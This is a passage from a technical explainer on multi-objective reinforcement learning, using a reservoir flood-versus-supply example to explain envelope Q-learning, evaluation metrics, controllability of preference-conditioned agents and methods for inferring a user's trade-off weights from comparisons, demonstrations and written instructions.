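Suppose the agent is learning to run the reservoir with a weight of 0.7 on flood safety. The best future it has found for that weight from the next state has a value of (50, 45), which scores 48.5 points. While training with a weight of 0.3, it found another future from that state with a value of (95, 20). This future scores only 42.5 at a weight of 0.3, but 72.5 at 0.7. An update that searches only over actions uses just the entries for 0.7, so it misses this future. The envelope update also searches over weights, so it can use this future immediately. If the last step gave a reward of (2, 1) and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the target becomes (87.5, 19) instead of (47, 41.5).

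The agent can also reuse old experience. A stored step consists of a state, an action, a reward vector and the next state, and none of these depends on the weights once the agent has acted. The program therefore draws a batch of stored steps and a batch of random weightings, and computes a target for every combination. This way, the agent can learn about water supply from a day when it was trying to prevent floods. Searching all possible weightings for the best $\mathbf{w}'$ would take too long, so the program searches only the ones it has drawn.

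The network learns from two measures of error. The first is the squared distance between the target and predicted vectors, which keeps the predictions realistic but is hard to minimise because the best policy can change abruptly with the weights. The second is the difference between the vectors' weighted totals. Training starts with the first measure and gradually shifts to the second.

Yang and colleagues prove that repeated exact updates converge to the correct weighted totals for every weighting, because each round multiplies the largest error in those totals by at most $\gamma$. The vectors behind the totals may still differ. For example, plans A and C tie at equal weights, and the proof allows either. The proof covers only weighted sums, and it does not account for a neural network's errors or for searching only a sample of weightings.

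Chen and colleagues cite a later result that weighted sums can reach any point on the front. That result assumes that policies may act at random, like the coin toss between A and C, so it does not help an authority that wants plan B.

The 2019 experiments compared the method with an earlier one that also used a single network but searched only over actions. In Deep Sea Treasure, a small grid where a submarine trades time against treasure, the new method scored 0.994 and the earlier one 0.989 on a measure that combines the share of the best solutions the agent found with the share of its solutions that were among the best. The gap was wider in a task with six nutrients and 64 possible fruits, each best for some weighting (0.987 against 0.914). In a version of Super Mario with five objectives, the average weighted score was 321 against 163, but the standard deviations over five runs were 147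 and 78. Both methods got worse when the number of fruits rose to 128. By 2026, envelope Q-learning was one of 11 baselines in the comparison by Chen and colleagues.

### Hypervolume and sparsity

Researchers usually compare such methods by the set of outcomes each one finds. The most common measure is the *hypervolume*, the size of the region that the outcomes dominate, counted from a fixed reference point. With two objectives it is an area. Take plans A (95, 20), B (55, 50) and C (20, 95) and the reference point (0, 0). Each plan covers a rectangle between that point and its own scores. Where safety is between 0 and 20, the highest rectangle reaches 95. Between 20 and 55 it reaches 50, and between 55 and 95 it reaches 20. The total area is

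$$20 \times 95 + 35 \times 50 + 40 \times 20 = 4450$$

Without B, the hypervolume would be 3,400. Plan D adds nothing, because its rectangle lies inside B's. The hypervolume also depends heavily on the reference point. If that point moves to (20, 20), A and C cover no area and the whole hypervolume of 1,050 comes from B.

*Sparsity* measures the gaps between neighbouring outcomes. For each objective, one sorts the scores, squares the gaps and adds them up, then divides the grand total by the number of outcomes minus one. The gaps on safety are 40 and 35, and those on supply are 45 and 30, so

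$$\frac{(40^2 + 35^2) + (45^2 + 30^2)}{2} = 2875$$

Without B, sparsity rises to 11,250. Lower sparsity is supposed to be better because a dense set gives the user finer choices, but it doesn't guarantee a good range. Two nearly identical plans at (50, 50) and (51, 49) would have a sparsity of 2.

### Whether the agent follows its weights

Neither measure depends on which weights led to which outcome. A faulty agent might run plan C when the authority puts most weight on safety and plan A when it puts most weight on supply. It would have a hypervolume of 3,400 and a sparsity of 11,250, the same as an agent that chooses the correct plan for each weighting. A third common measure, *expected utility*, averages the best weighted score in the set over many weightings. It doesn't reveal the fault either, because it is calculated as if the agent always ran the best policy in the set.

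de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, ran into the same trouble with real agents. They trained a preference-conditioned agent on three games and compared it with two agents that never saw the weights. For each algorithm and game they trained 30 agents and kept the best, then tested it with 30 evenly spaced weightings. As a measure of control, they used the rank correlation between the weight on an objective and the return on it. A value of 1 means that more weight always brought a higher return, and a negative value means that more weight tended to bring a lower one. The table shows the standard single-objective agent beside the preference-conditioned one.

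| Game | Hypervolume, agent that ignores weights | Hypervolume, preference-conditioned agent | Rank correlations of the conditioned agent, by objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online battle game (MOBA) | 1.33 | 0.37 | 0.52, 0.74, 0.06 |
| Snake | 1.17 | 1.02 | −0.16, −0.66, 0.96 |
| Tetris | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.87, 0.73, 0.70 |

In two of the three games, the agent that ignored the weights had the higher hypervolume. It played better, and a single outcome that is good on every objective gives a high hypervolume by itself. The correlations also show a serious fault in Snake, where putting more weight on one objective tended to lower the agent's return on it. De las Heras Molins and colleagues suspect that a badly designed reward is the cause.

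Rank correlation also has weaknesses. A perfect agent for the reservoir would switch from C to A at equal weights and make no other changes, so its correlation over many evenly spaced weightings would be only about 0.87. An agent whose safety score rose gradually from 50.0 to 50.1 as the weight increased would have a correlation of 1. The correlation should therefore appear alongside the returns themselves, but it is quick to compute and detects a fault that the usual measures miss.

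Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) make control the aim of training in *Preference Controllable Reinforcement Learning with Advanced Multi-Objective Optimization*. They add a term to the optimisation to keep a preference-conditioned policy's behaviour within the region of the front that matches the user's weights. They analyse the convergence of this optimisation and report significantly better control than existing methods in environments with up to six objectives. This evidence depends on their measure of control, which de las Heras Molins and colleagues identify as cosine similarity between the direction of the weights and the direction of the returns. With equal weights, plans A and C both get a similarity of 0.84, so one cannot tell from this score which objective the agent is neglecting.

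It is not clear that the two directions should match. *PD-MORL* (2022), an earlier method for preference-conditioned policies, allowed for fronts that don't line up with the weights. It fits a function that maps each weighting to the available solutions, and trains with the adjusted weights.

GraphAllocBench, a 2026 benchmark by Jiang and colleagues for preference-conditioned policies, includes an ordering score based on the correlation between weights and returns. This is an improvement, but de las Heras Molins and colleagues object that the score combines all objectives into one figure. The three correlations for Snake average 0.05, which would hide that the agent handled one objective well and got another backwards.

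### Preparing for any reward

Chen and colleagues train an agent on more tasks than the user will ask for. They start from *reward-free reinforcement learning*, in which an agent explores without any reward and prepares for any reward it may be given later. *Accommodating Picky Customers* (2020) describes a smaller version of the problem, in which the agent knows the objectives but not their weights and has to prepare only for weighted sums. The two problems become the same if there are as many objectives as state-action pairs.

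The method uses two networks. Network $\mathbf{B}$ turns each state and action into a list of numbers, and averaging these lists, multiplied by the reward, produces a code $\mathbf{z}$ for the task. Network $\mathbf{F}$ uses the code to estimate the value of an action:

$$\mathbf{z} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{B}(s,a)\,(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r})\big], \qquad Q(s,a,\mathbf{z}) = \mathbf{F}(s,a,\mathbf{z})\cdot\mathbf{z}$$

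When the user changes the weights, the program only has to compute a new average over stored steps.

The original reward-free method practised on random codes and did poorly here. Most random codes have little to do with any weighting of the objectives. Chen and colleagues instead draw random weights and compute the code from a small random batch of stored steps. The small batch makes the code vary slightly each time, so the agent practises on tasks similar but not identical to the ones it needs. They also add an error term that trains the networks on the observed rewards.

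The method was tested on simulated robots with up to five objectives, using 3 million steps of experience and five runs per task. It had the best or nearly the best hypervolume and average weighted score on every task. Across 500 random weightings, each baseline matched or beat it less than half the time. In another test, the agents trained only on equal weights and on weightings that put everything on one objective. The two strongest baselines then did noticeably worse, while the new method lost little. This matters because no training run can cover every weighting of five objectives.

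The method can also add objectives after training. Chen and colleagues trained a one-legged hopping robot on two objectives, then added others, such as jump height, and computed new codes without retraining. For a dam, one might score old records for river ecology and ask the same agent to take it into account, but this can work only if the agent has seen enough of the relevant situations. Chen and colleagues name exploration as the main limitation, especially where rewards are rare. This is a concern for dams because floods are rare.

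### Training from logged data

Trial and error is unacceptable for many critical decisions, but records of past decisions often exist. In *offline* training, the agent learns from these records without acting. Most offline methods for several objectives require the weights that each recorded decision followed, but operators seldom write them down.

*TORA* (Li, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using a separate planner for each objective. The planners are *diffusion models*, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a plan, here a series of future states, remains. Training begins with one general planner that imitates all the data. A copy is then trained for each objective on pairs of stretches from the data, labelled by which one scored higher on that objective. Each copy learns to make the better stretch more likely while staying close to the general planner.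 To produce a plan, the system multiplies each planner's noise correction by the user's weight for that objective and adds the results at every step. Another network works out the actions that lead from one planned state to the next.

The sum has a justification in probability. Let $R_i(\tau)$ be the return of plan $\tau$ on objective $i$, $p_{\text{ref}}$ the general planner's distribution, and $\beta$ the strength of the pull towards it. Leaving aside which plans are physically possible, the ideal planner for one objective and the weighted product of all of them are

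$$p_i(\tau) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(\tau)\,e^{R_i(\tau)/\beta}, \qquad \prod_i p_i(\tau)^{w_i} \propto p_{\text{ref}}(\tau)\,e^{\sum_i w_i R_i(\tau)/\beta}$$

The product is the ideal planner for the weighted sum. Diffusion models work with the slope of the logarithm of the probability, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. One weakness is that the labels record which stretch did better but not by how much, so a weight of 0.6 need not mean what it does in a weighted sum of the original scores.

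On three of four simulated robots, each tested with 501 weightings, TORA had a higher hypervolume than the other methods that train without weights. On the fourth, it was just behind (3.17 against 3.19). It also roughly matched MODULI, a diffusion planner trained with the weights, though it scored slightly lower on one robot. Given the game results, these scores don't establish that the robots followed the weights.

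TORA also kept safety violations within the permitted limit in all six tasks of a second benchmark. OASIS, an earlier method, did too, and it collected far more reward on two of the tasks (0.76 against 0.42, and 0.60 against 0.16). Li and colleagues chose the weights by running several combinations and keeping the one with the highest reward that met the limit. Testing weights this way is harmless in a simulator, but on a real dam it would bring back the trial and error that offline training is meant to avoid.

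Adding an objective is easier than with a single network, since it takes one more planner and no changes to the others. But Li and colleagues warn that the approach struggles with noisy records and highly random environments. A river with unpredictable inflow is one such environment.

### Letting the user narrow the search

If only one policy will ever run, covering the whole front wastes effort. Zeng, in a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, modified PGMORL so that the user guides the search. In each generation the user picks a favourite from the current undominated policies. For each of its scores $z$, the program then sets a lower bound

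$$\ell(z) = z - \delta\sqrt{|z|}$$

and trains further only those policies that meet the bound on every objective. The margin $\delta$ leaves some room for exploration. With $\delta = 1$, a user who picks plan B at (55, 50) sets bounds of about 47.6 and 42.9. Plan D stays in as a candidate for improvement, and A and C drop out. The bounds tighten as better policies appear, but the user can still go back to an older policy outside them.

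People would have tired of answering questions throughout training, so Zeng used artificial users that always picked the policy with the highest weighted sum. In two simulated tasks, a car climbing a hill and a running robot, the guided search was faster than ordinary PGMORL when the user favoured one objective, but it could get stuck at a local optimum. Unlike these artificial users, a real person may well change their mind after seeing what is possible, and might pick plan B over both A and C. Even then, each policy still trains on a weighted sum, which could push it away from B again.

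### Language models trained on several rewards

People want language models to be helpful, safe and sometimes funny, and these aims can conflict. *One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual training from human feedback fits one fixed reward to average ratings, so it adapts poorly to people who want a different balance. The paper aims for a single model that adapts to each user's trade-off, as does the work on preference-controllable reinforcement learning, whose four authors also worked on this paper. *Controllable Preference Optimization* (2024) has a related design, in which the user sets conditions on some objectives and training maximises the rest.

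The population is the least suited of the three designs to large language models. Kong, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Optimization*, consider training many large models and evolving new ones from them too computationally demanding. A less demanding option is to train one model per objective and combine the models at use, much as TORA does with its planners.

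The difficulty is combining the models. Averaging their parameters may work for objectives that are compatible but can fail for those that compete. Averaging their next-word predictions tends to make the text incoherent, because these predictions retain little of each model's information about the context. In earlier work, Kong and colleagues got better results by combining the models' internal activations, but the combined models still performed worse than models trained for a particular trade-off. TORA's success with robots is therefore only weak evidence that the same method will work for text.

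Checking whether a system follows the user's weights is a problem here too. Kong and colleagues propose a benchmark with eight measures, including hypervolume, training cost and performance under a user's stated preferences. None of them directly tests whether answers become safer when the user raises the weight on safety.

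## Inferring a person's weights from choices and demonstrations

A preference-conditioned policy takes a person's weights as input, but few people can state theirs reliably. Most can say which of two plans they prefer, and an experienced operator can do the job while a program records it. For the reservoir, the preference module only has to find the safety weight $w$ that best explains these choices and demonstrations.

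### Learning from one answer

People misread tables, change their minds and find close calls hard. The module therefore needs a model of how often someone with given weights would give each answer. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The chance that a person with weight $w$ prefers plan $X$ to plan $Y$ is

$$P(X \succ Y \mid w) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_w(X) - u_w(Y))/s}}$$

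where $u_w$ is the weighted sum and $s$ sets how many points count as a clear difference. Equal scores give a chance of 50 per cent, a lead of $s$ points gives 73 per cent, and a lead of $3s$ gives 95 per cent.

Suppose the module considers three safety weights, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and finds them equally likely. It shows the operator plan A (95 for safety, 20 for supply) and plan C (20 and 95), and the operator picks A. With $s = 30$, the calculation looks like this:

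| Safety weight | A's lead over C | Chance of picking A | Belief before | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −30 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.7 | 30 | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.49 |

The module computes the last column with Bayes' rule, multiplying the prior belief in each weight by the chance of the observed answer under that weight, then rescaling the results to sum to one. For the weight 0.3, the prior belief of one third times the 0.27 chance of the answer is 0.09, and dividing by the total of 0.50 gives 0.18. The average weight rises from 0.50 to 0.56. If the operator gave the same answer to another question with the same scores, the belief in 0.7 would rise to 0.62.

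The result depends heavily on $s$. With $s = 1$, a 30-point lead makes the answer practically certain, so a single answer would nearly rule out a weight of 0.3. If the operator had misread the table, it would take more than forty contrary answers to make 0.3 more likely than 0.5 again. *MORAL* (Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues, 2022) faced this problem because some of its rewards came from neural networks, which can produce numbers on any scale. It divides each learned reward by the average return of a policy trained to maximise it, which keeps one answer from ruling out a large range of weights.

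### Choosing the next question

People tire of questions, so each one should change the module's belief as much as possible. Peschl and colleagues choose the pair of behaviours that solves

$$\max_{(X,Y)} \; \min\Big(\mathbb{E}_w\big[1 - P(X \succ Y \mid w)\big],\; \mathbb{E}_w\big[1 - P(Y \succ X \mid w)\big]\Big)$$

where $\mathbb{E}_w$ is an average over the current belief. Each answer makes some weights less plausible, and the terms in the brackets measure how much belief each answer would remove. The program looks at the answer that would remove less and picks the pair for which even that amount is large. In practice, it favours questions whose answer it cannot predict.

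After the update in the table, B against C scores 0.50, the highest possible value, and A against C scores 0.43. The next question would therefore be about B and C.

The reservoir example also shows a weakness in the formula. B beats D by exactly 5 points at every weight, so the operator's choice between them gives no information about $w$. Yet the pair scores 0.46, more than A against C, because with $s = 30$ a 5-point lead makes the two answers almost equally likely. The formula does not distinguish between answers that are unpredictable because the weights are unknown and answers that are unpredictable because the plans are close. A common alternative is to calculate how much the answer should reduce uncertainty about the weights on average. By that measure, B against D scores zero, and another question like A against C scores about three times as high as B against C. The new question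 should use different wording or plans, however, because someone who sees the identical question twice will probably repeat the answer.

### Asking while the agent trains

MORAL (Multi-Objective Reinforced Active Learning) combines this questioning with training. It learns one reward from recordings of each expert, and the designer can also write a reward for the main task by hand. The comparisons are then needed only to determine the weights on these rewards.

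The agent trains for a while on a weighted sum, using the average weights under the current belief. Meanwhile, the program draws random pairs of the agent's recent runs, scores them with the formula above and keeps the best pair. It then asks an expert to compare the two runs, updates its belief and resumes training with the new average. This produces one policy for one trade-off, so no training time goes into the rest of the Pareto front.

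Peschl and colleagues tested MORAL with scripted teachers in two small grid worlds. In one, six people are lost in a burning building with a fire extinguisher in a corner. The hand-written reward counted only time spent at the extinguisher, while a reward learned from 50 artificial demonstrations represented rescuing people. The teacher always preferred the run that rescued more people and considered the fire only to break ties. After 25 questions, the agent rescued 5.76 people on average and spent about 40 of its 75 steps on the fire. After ten questions, it already rescued people consistently but spent less time on the fire.

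The teacher followed a strict order of priority. Weights can reproduce it in this case because rescues are counted in whole numbers and time is limited, so with a large enough weight on rescues, the option that rescues more people always scores higher.

The team also trained a baseline agent on a single reward model learned from 1,000 comparisons. It rescued almost as many people (5.62) but spent only about 12 steps on the fire. This suggests that learning a few weights takes far fewer comparisons than learning a whole reward, although MORAL also had the demonstrations and the hand-written reward to start from. The baseline's extra comparisons were meant to make up for that advantage.

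In the second world, an agent has 50 steps to deliver packages, help people and clean tiles, preferably without breaking vases. The teacher had a target ratio for the three tasks, such as 3:1:1, and preferred the run that came closer to it. With 25 questions for each ratio, most of the trained agents closely matched their targets. But this teacher looked only at proportions so, unlike any real supervisor, with a target of 1:1:1 it would prefer an agent that does each task once to one that does them five, five and four times.

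The match kept improving as the number of chosen questions grew, whereas 50 random questions gave a worse match than 25. Peschl and colleagues also replaced some of the 50 answers with random ones. Replacing a tenth of them made the match much worse, and further errors had less effect. Even with 30 per cent random answers, chosen questions did slightly better than random questions with perfect answers. Human mistakes are rarely random, though. An operator who dreads floods after a recent one may overrate safety in every answer, and asking more questions won't correct that bias.

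In another test, a hostile teacher always preferred the run that broke more vases, but the agent still learned to break fewer. Both experts in the recordings had avoided vases, so no weighting of the two learned rewards could favour breaking them. This protection disappears if even one of the rewards permits the harm. It also limits honest users, who can't get any behaviour that the available objectives don't reward.

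MORAL bases its questions on the agent's current behavior, so it can settle on a trade-off that is only the best among similar ones. Peschl and colleagues suggest using a separate exploration policy to find more varied runs, particularly in environments where rewards are rare.

### Reading weights from behaviour

An operator who has run a dam for years has already made thousands of trade-offs. *Inverse reinforcement learning* works backwards from such records to a reward that would explain them. In a widely used version, the chance of a course of action grows exponentially with its total reward. If the environment has no randomness and the objectives are known, this becomes

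$$P(\tau \mid w) \propto e^{u_w(\tau)/s}$$

where $\tau$ is the recorded behaviour. When there are only two possible behaviours, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

Suppose the operator ran plan A when B and C were also available. If the module again starts with equal beliefs in the weights 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, its updated beliefs in them are 0.18, 0.33 and 0.49, the same rounded figures as for the comparison of A with C.

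Demonstrations are often ambiguous, however. Plan A is best for every weight above 0.5, so an operator with a weight of 0.55 and one with a weight of 0.9 would both run it every year. If the formula treats each year as an independent choice, it does not account for this ambiguity, and after ten years of plan A the module would assign a probability of about 98 per cent to 0.7, the highest weight it considers. The operator may also have kept the lake low because of a faulty gate, or out of habit. Researchers have studied the operation of a real lake, Lake Como in Italy, where the records also show what the operators did under the conditions they faced.

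Inverse reinforcement learning is usually slow, since testing a candidate reward means working out how someone with that reward would behave. A preference-conditioned policy makes this much faster because it has already learned how to behave under any weights. Hwang, Weihs and colleagues (2023), in *Promptable Behaviors*, use such a policy for a robot that moves through houses. They look for the weights under which the policy would most likely have taken the person's recorded actions:

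$$\min_{\mathbf{w}} \; -\sum_{t} \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t; \mathbf{w})$$

The program starts from several different weightings, improves each in small steps until the fit stops getting better, and averages the results. It adjusts at most five numbers and leaves the policy unchanged. Averaging makes the estimate more stable, but if two very different weightings fit the recording equally well, the average may fit it poorly.

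Dynamic weight-based preference inference, a method by Lu, Mannion and Mason, also starts from an agent that can follow any weights. The agent produces behaviour under many known weightings, and a second network learns to recover the weights from the behaviour. Once trained, this network can estimate a person's weights from a recording without a new search. Both methods depend on the person behaving roughly like the trained agent. If the person does the job better or worse than the agent, or in a different way, the estimated weights may reflect that difference instead of the person's preferences.

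### Comparing groups of runs

Hwang and colleagues also let people state their preferences through comparisons or in words, so researchers can compare the methods on the same robot. The robot searches simulated houses for an object, and its five objectives are saving time, taking a short path, exploring the house, seeing many objects and staying safe. Someone with a sleeping child wants a quiet robot that doesn't bump into things, while someone in a hurry wants a fast one. The weights also affect how often the robot finds the object. It succeeded in 60 per cent of trials with equal weights, but in 50 per cent when safety had four times the weight of each other objective.

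Asking people about single runs works poorly because luck has a large effect on each run. A careful robot may hit a chair by chance, while a reckless one may have a clear path. The team therefore showed people two groups of runs, each produced with its own set of weights. Each answer rules out some of the possible weights, and the program picks a likely set from those that remain.

The team collected demonstrations and answers from real people for five scenarios, each prioritising one or two objectives. They used cosine similarity to compare the inferred weights with weights that experts chose, where 1 means the same proportions. Participants then watched pairs of runs and picked the one that suited a scenario better. Chance would be 50 per cent in the last column of the table.

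| Evidence from the user | Number | Similarity to experts' weights | How often people preferred the matching run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 1 | 0.71 | 56% |
| Comparisons of single runs | 50 | 0.36 | 55% |
| Comparisons of groups of two | 25 | 0.94 | 65% |
| Comparisons of groups of five | 10 | 0.86 | 59% |
| Written instruction | 1 | 0.61 | 60% |

Comparisons of single runs needed 500 answers to reach a similarity of 0.90, while comparisons of groups of two exceeded that with 25. The user's time falls by less than the number of answers, because comparing groups means watching more runs per answer. For example, 50 pairs of single runs, 25 pairs of groups of two and 10 pairs of groups of five all involve watching 100 runs.

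The last column shows that even the best method produced the preferred run only 65 per cent of the time, although its weights were close to those of the experts. Part of the reason may be that weights are hard to infer from a single run, which was the reason for using groups.

The similarity scores also need a baseline. Equal weights of 0.2 for each objective, chosen without any information about the person, would score 0.45 for someone who cared about only one objective and 0.63 for someone who cared equally about two. On that measure, the written instruction may have done no better than a guess. Participants still picked the runs based on the instruction more often than those based on the demonstration, even though the demonstration's weights were closer to the experts'. For anyone who has to rely on the robot, the participants' judgement of its behaviour is a better test than the similarity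 scores.

### From sentences to weights

To get weights from the written instructions, Hwang and colleagues gave ChatGPT a description of the task and the objectives. Asking it to reason step by step raised the similarity from 0.53 to 0.61. Adding six worked examples from experts did not help, and combining the examples with step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 0.48. These differences are erratic and come from only a handful of scenarios, so it is hard to know which prompt would work best for a new user.

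A fixed set of weights also misses that people want different things in different places. Sethuraman, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation*, built a system for a real robot that takes its surroundings into account. A user might type that the robot should stay further away from people in crowded areas. The system turns this into weights in three steps:

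1. A model that handles both images and text looks at the camera picture and lists the room type, the lighting, nearby objects with rough distances, and whether anyone is present.
2. A language model turns the user's sentence into a written rule that applies in certain surroundings, and stores it with an explanation. It can also revise older rules or delete those that conflict with the new one. It may not add rules that conflict with avoiding collisions or reaching the goal.
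3. Another language model reads the current surroundings and the stored rules, and sets four numbers between 0 and 1, for path efficiency, distance from obstacles, distance from people, and speed. A preference-conditioned policy steers the robot with these numbers.

The stored rules have an advantage over a bare list of weights because a user can read them and correct mistakes. In a study, 24 participants gave the rules a score of 6.35 out of 7 for ease of interpretation with the better of two language models. They rated only the text and did not see a robot act on it.

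To test the numbers, the researchers wrote down the right values for 27 scenes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.10 with the best language model and 0.44 with the worst. An operator who switches to a faster or cheaper model could therefore get a robot that behaves quite differently after the same instruction.

They also ran a real robot five times under each setting in an office, a kitchen and a supermarket. When the user asked it to keep away from people, its average distance from them rose from 1.01 to 1.25 metres in the office and from 1.42 to 2.01 metres in the kitchen. Raising the weight on efficiency shortened its path in the kitchen from 3.26 to 2.96 metres, but its speed also fell from 0.24 to 0.09 metres per second. A user who asked for efficiency would probably not expect the robot to move at less than half its former speed.

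Reading the scene took almost 10 seconds on average, and setting the weights took another 3. The policy runs separately, so the robot keeps moving in the meantime, but it uses the old weights. At its normal speed, it covers about 3 metres in 13 seconds, roughly the length of the test routes. Sethuraman and colleagues warn that the image model may also detect a person who is not there, or miss one who is. They suggest cross-checking the outputs of several models, and asking the user when a new preference conflicts with a stored rule. Both seem necessary before such a system controls anything dangerous, and collision avoidance should not depend on the language models at all.

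### When no weights fit

All of these systems assume that the user's trade-off is a weighted sum. Suppose the reservoir operator instead prefers the balanced plan B (55, 50) to both A and C, as someone who judges by the Chebyshev rule might. No weight fits both preferences, because preferring B to A requires a safety weight below 0.43 and preferring B to C requires one above 0.56.

The module will not report an error, because in the Bradley-Terry model every answer has some chance of occurring under every weight. If it starts with equal probabilities for weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, the two answers change those probabilities to 0.31, 0.35 and 0.34, which looks like the result of a few uninformative questions. If the operator gives the same two answers many times and the module considers every weight from 0 to 1, its belief narrows to a weight of about 0.56, at which plan A has the highest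 score. The module then confidently recommends A, even though the operator has said every time that B is better.

One remedy is to drop the weights from the preference model. In *Human-in-the-Loop Policy Optimization for Preference-Based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Li and Guo (2024) estimate the operator's satisfaction directly from a policy's scores with a *Gaussian process*. This statistical model fits a smooth curve or surface through limited data and estimates the uncertainty at each point. The operator can call one policy better than, worse than or equal to another. If the operator prefers B to A and C, the surface can be highest near B.

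The method first trains a small set of policies for evenly spread weights, without any user input. In early trials, asking questions from the very start did not work because the first policies were so poor that comparing them misled the user. After this stage, the user is repeatedly asked to compare two policies. The program favours policies with a high predicted appeal to the user, with a bonus for those whose appeal is uncertain or that have rarely been shown. It then keeps the most promising 80 per cent of the policies, replaces the rest with policies that have similar weights to those kept, and trains them all further.

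Li and Guo used 40 questions per run and tested the method on seven simulated robot tasks and a system of three small power grids, two of which could store energy. The grid system's objectives were the benefit to the main grid, the benefit to the small grids, and the amount of energy in storage at the end. On this task, the policies from their method dominated all those found by an evolutionary algorithm designed for the same problem. The robot results varied more. When a simulated humanoid was supposed to run fast, their method's best policy was 2.36 from the target, compared with 3.80 for PGMORL and 5.60 for MORAL. On several other tasks, the methods' best policies were equally good or nearly so.

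These tests provide little evidence about operators who prefer B, because the simulated user always cared about one objective above all others, a preference that weights can describe well. The policies also train on weighted sums by default, which could prevent them from reaching B, as in Zeng's method. Li and Guo note that their framework can use other combining rules, and someone who expects balanced preferences should use one. A later version of *Human-in-the-Loop Policy Optimization for Preference-Based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, for the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, adds a simulated four-legged robot. It reports that comparisons led to running that looked more natural and used less energy than the running produced by existing methods.

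If the module does use weights, it should at least check whether they explain the answers. At a weight of 0.56, the model gives "B over A" a 42 per cent chance and "B over C" a 50 per cent chance, or 21 per cent for both together. Tossing a coin for each answer would get both right 25 per cent of the time. When even the best weights predict a person's answers worse than coin tosses, the module should stop and tell the operator that something is wrong.

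A poor fit can also mean that the operator is careless. To check, the module can repeat some questions later, with the plans in a different order. Careless answers will change, while an operator who follows another rule will keep giving the same ones. The module can then fit several rules to half of the answers and test which best predicts the other half. The candidates should include the Chebyshev rule and a minimum level of safety, since an operator with an unstated safety floor of 50 would also prefer B to both A and C.

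None of these checks works unless the operator sees plan B. If the questions cover only plans A and C, the answers will be perfectly consistent, and any weight on the right side of 0.5 will explain them. Plan B can easily be left out if the policies were trained only on weighted sums. Some questions should therefore include plans that no weights would select, even though the formula for choosing questions may score them as less informative.

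## Learning the objectives themselves from comparisons

In the reservoir example, every plan already had a score for safety and for supply, so the preference module only had to find one weight. When nobody can write a formula for an objective, such as releasing water gently enough for people on the riverbank, the module also has to learn the scores for that objective from comparisons.

### One learned reward

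Researchers first worked out how to learn a single reward. Christiano, Leike and colleagues did this for simulated robots and Atari games in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017). A person sees two short clips of the agent's behaviour and picks the better one. A neural network called the *reward model* scores every step, and training adjusts it until the preferred clips tend to have higher total scores. The agent trains on these predicted scores, its new behaviour supplies new clips, and the cycle repeats.

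A single score per plan causes problems when objectives conflict. Suppose the operator answers half the questions in spring, when flood safety has a weight of 0.7, and half in August, when it has a weight of 0.3. The operator prefers plan A (95 for safety, 20 for supply) in spring and plan C (20 for safety, 95 for supply) in August. A model with one score per plan can only rate the two about equally and treat the disagreement as noise, although each answer was right for its season. The authority also can't change the trade-off later without collecting new comparisons.

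### One reward per objective

*Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, by Ni Mu, Yao Luan and Qing-Shan Jia, replaces the single score with a vector, and attaches a set of weights to each question. The teacher sees two clips and says which is better if, for example, safety counts for 0.7 and supply for 0.3, or gives no preference. The method, Pb-MORL, uses the Bradley-Terry model to calculate the chance that the teacher prefers clip 1 to clip 0:

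$$P(1 \succ 0 \mid \mathbf{w}) = \frac{e^{G_1}}{e^{G_0} + e^{G_1}}, \qquad G_i = \sum_t \gamma^t\, \mathbf{w}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{r}}(s_t^i, a_t^i)$$

Here $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ is the learned reward vector and $G_i$ is the predicted weighted total for clip $i$. Training adjusts $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ to make the teacher's answers as likely as possible.

The module can distinguish the objectives because the weights vary. Between plan A and plan B (55 and 50), the teacher picks A when all the weight is on safety and B when it is all on supply. The choice switches at a safety weight of 3/7, from which the module can infer that A's lead on safety is 4/3 times B's lead on supply. This is correct, since the leads are 40 and 30 points.

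Mu and colleagues prove that such a teacher can guide the search to the Pareto front. They assume that the teacher can compare any two clips under any weights, never gives contradictory answers, and judges by some true reward vector. If the clips are long enough, comparing all the policies under every weighting then yields only policies on the front, and yields the whole front if the front is convex (has no dents).

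Another theorem covers fronts with dents, such as the reservoir's. The teacher compares policies on safety alone and then on supply alone. These comparisons show which policies dominate others, so plan B stays on the list. But they only sort existing policies. To train new ones, Pb-MORL uses envelope Q-learning, which maximises weighted sums, so the training would still not favour plan B.

"Long enough" can also mean very long. If each step's weighted reward lies between −1 and 1, the discount factor is 0.99 and any two clips differ by at least one point, the guarantee requires clips of about 530 steps. The clips in the experiments had 3 to 10 steps, so the theorem is not the reason the method worked. Shorter clips may be enough in practice, and in one task six steps covered the whole episode.

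In every experiment, a scripted teacher computed the answers from the task's true rewards. Each round of questions covered 300 pairs of clips under ten weightings, for a total of 3,000 answers. The baseline was envelope Q-learning trained directly on the true rewards.

On Deep Sea Treasure, the submarine task, Pb-MORL achieved about the same expected utility as the baseline. On the task with fruits and six nutrients, it matched the baseline's expected utility and had a higher hypervolume. It had a lower hypervolume than the baseline on a third task, where an agent collects gold and a gem while avoiding two enemies. Mu and colleagues suggest that the reward model was imprecise there because rewards were rare.

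They also built an energy task in which an agent charges and discharges a storage system, given the stored energy, the renewable supply, the demand and the market price. One objective is to spend little on electricity, and the other is to discharge rarely, so that the equipment lasts longer. Pb-MORL had a higher expected utility than the baseline and about the same hypervolume. In simulated driving on a three-lane highway, with separate rewards for speed, keeping to the right-hand lane and avoiding collisions, it beat the baseline on both measures.

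### How a learned reward can beat the true one

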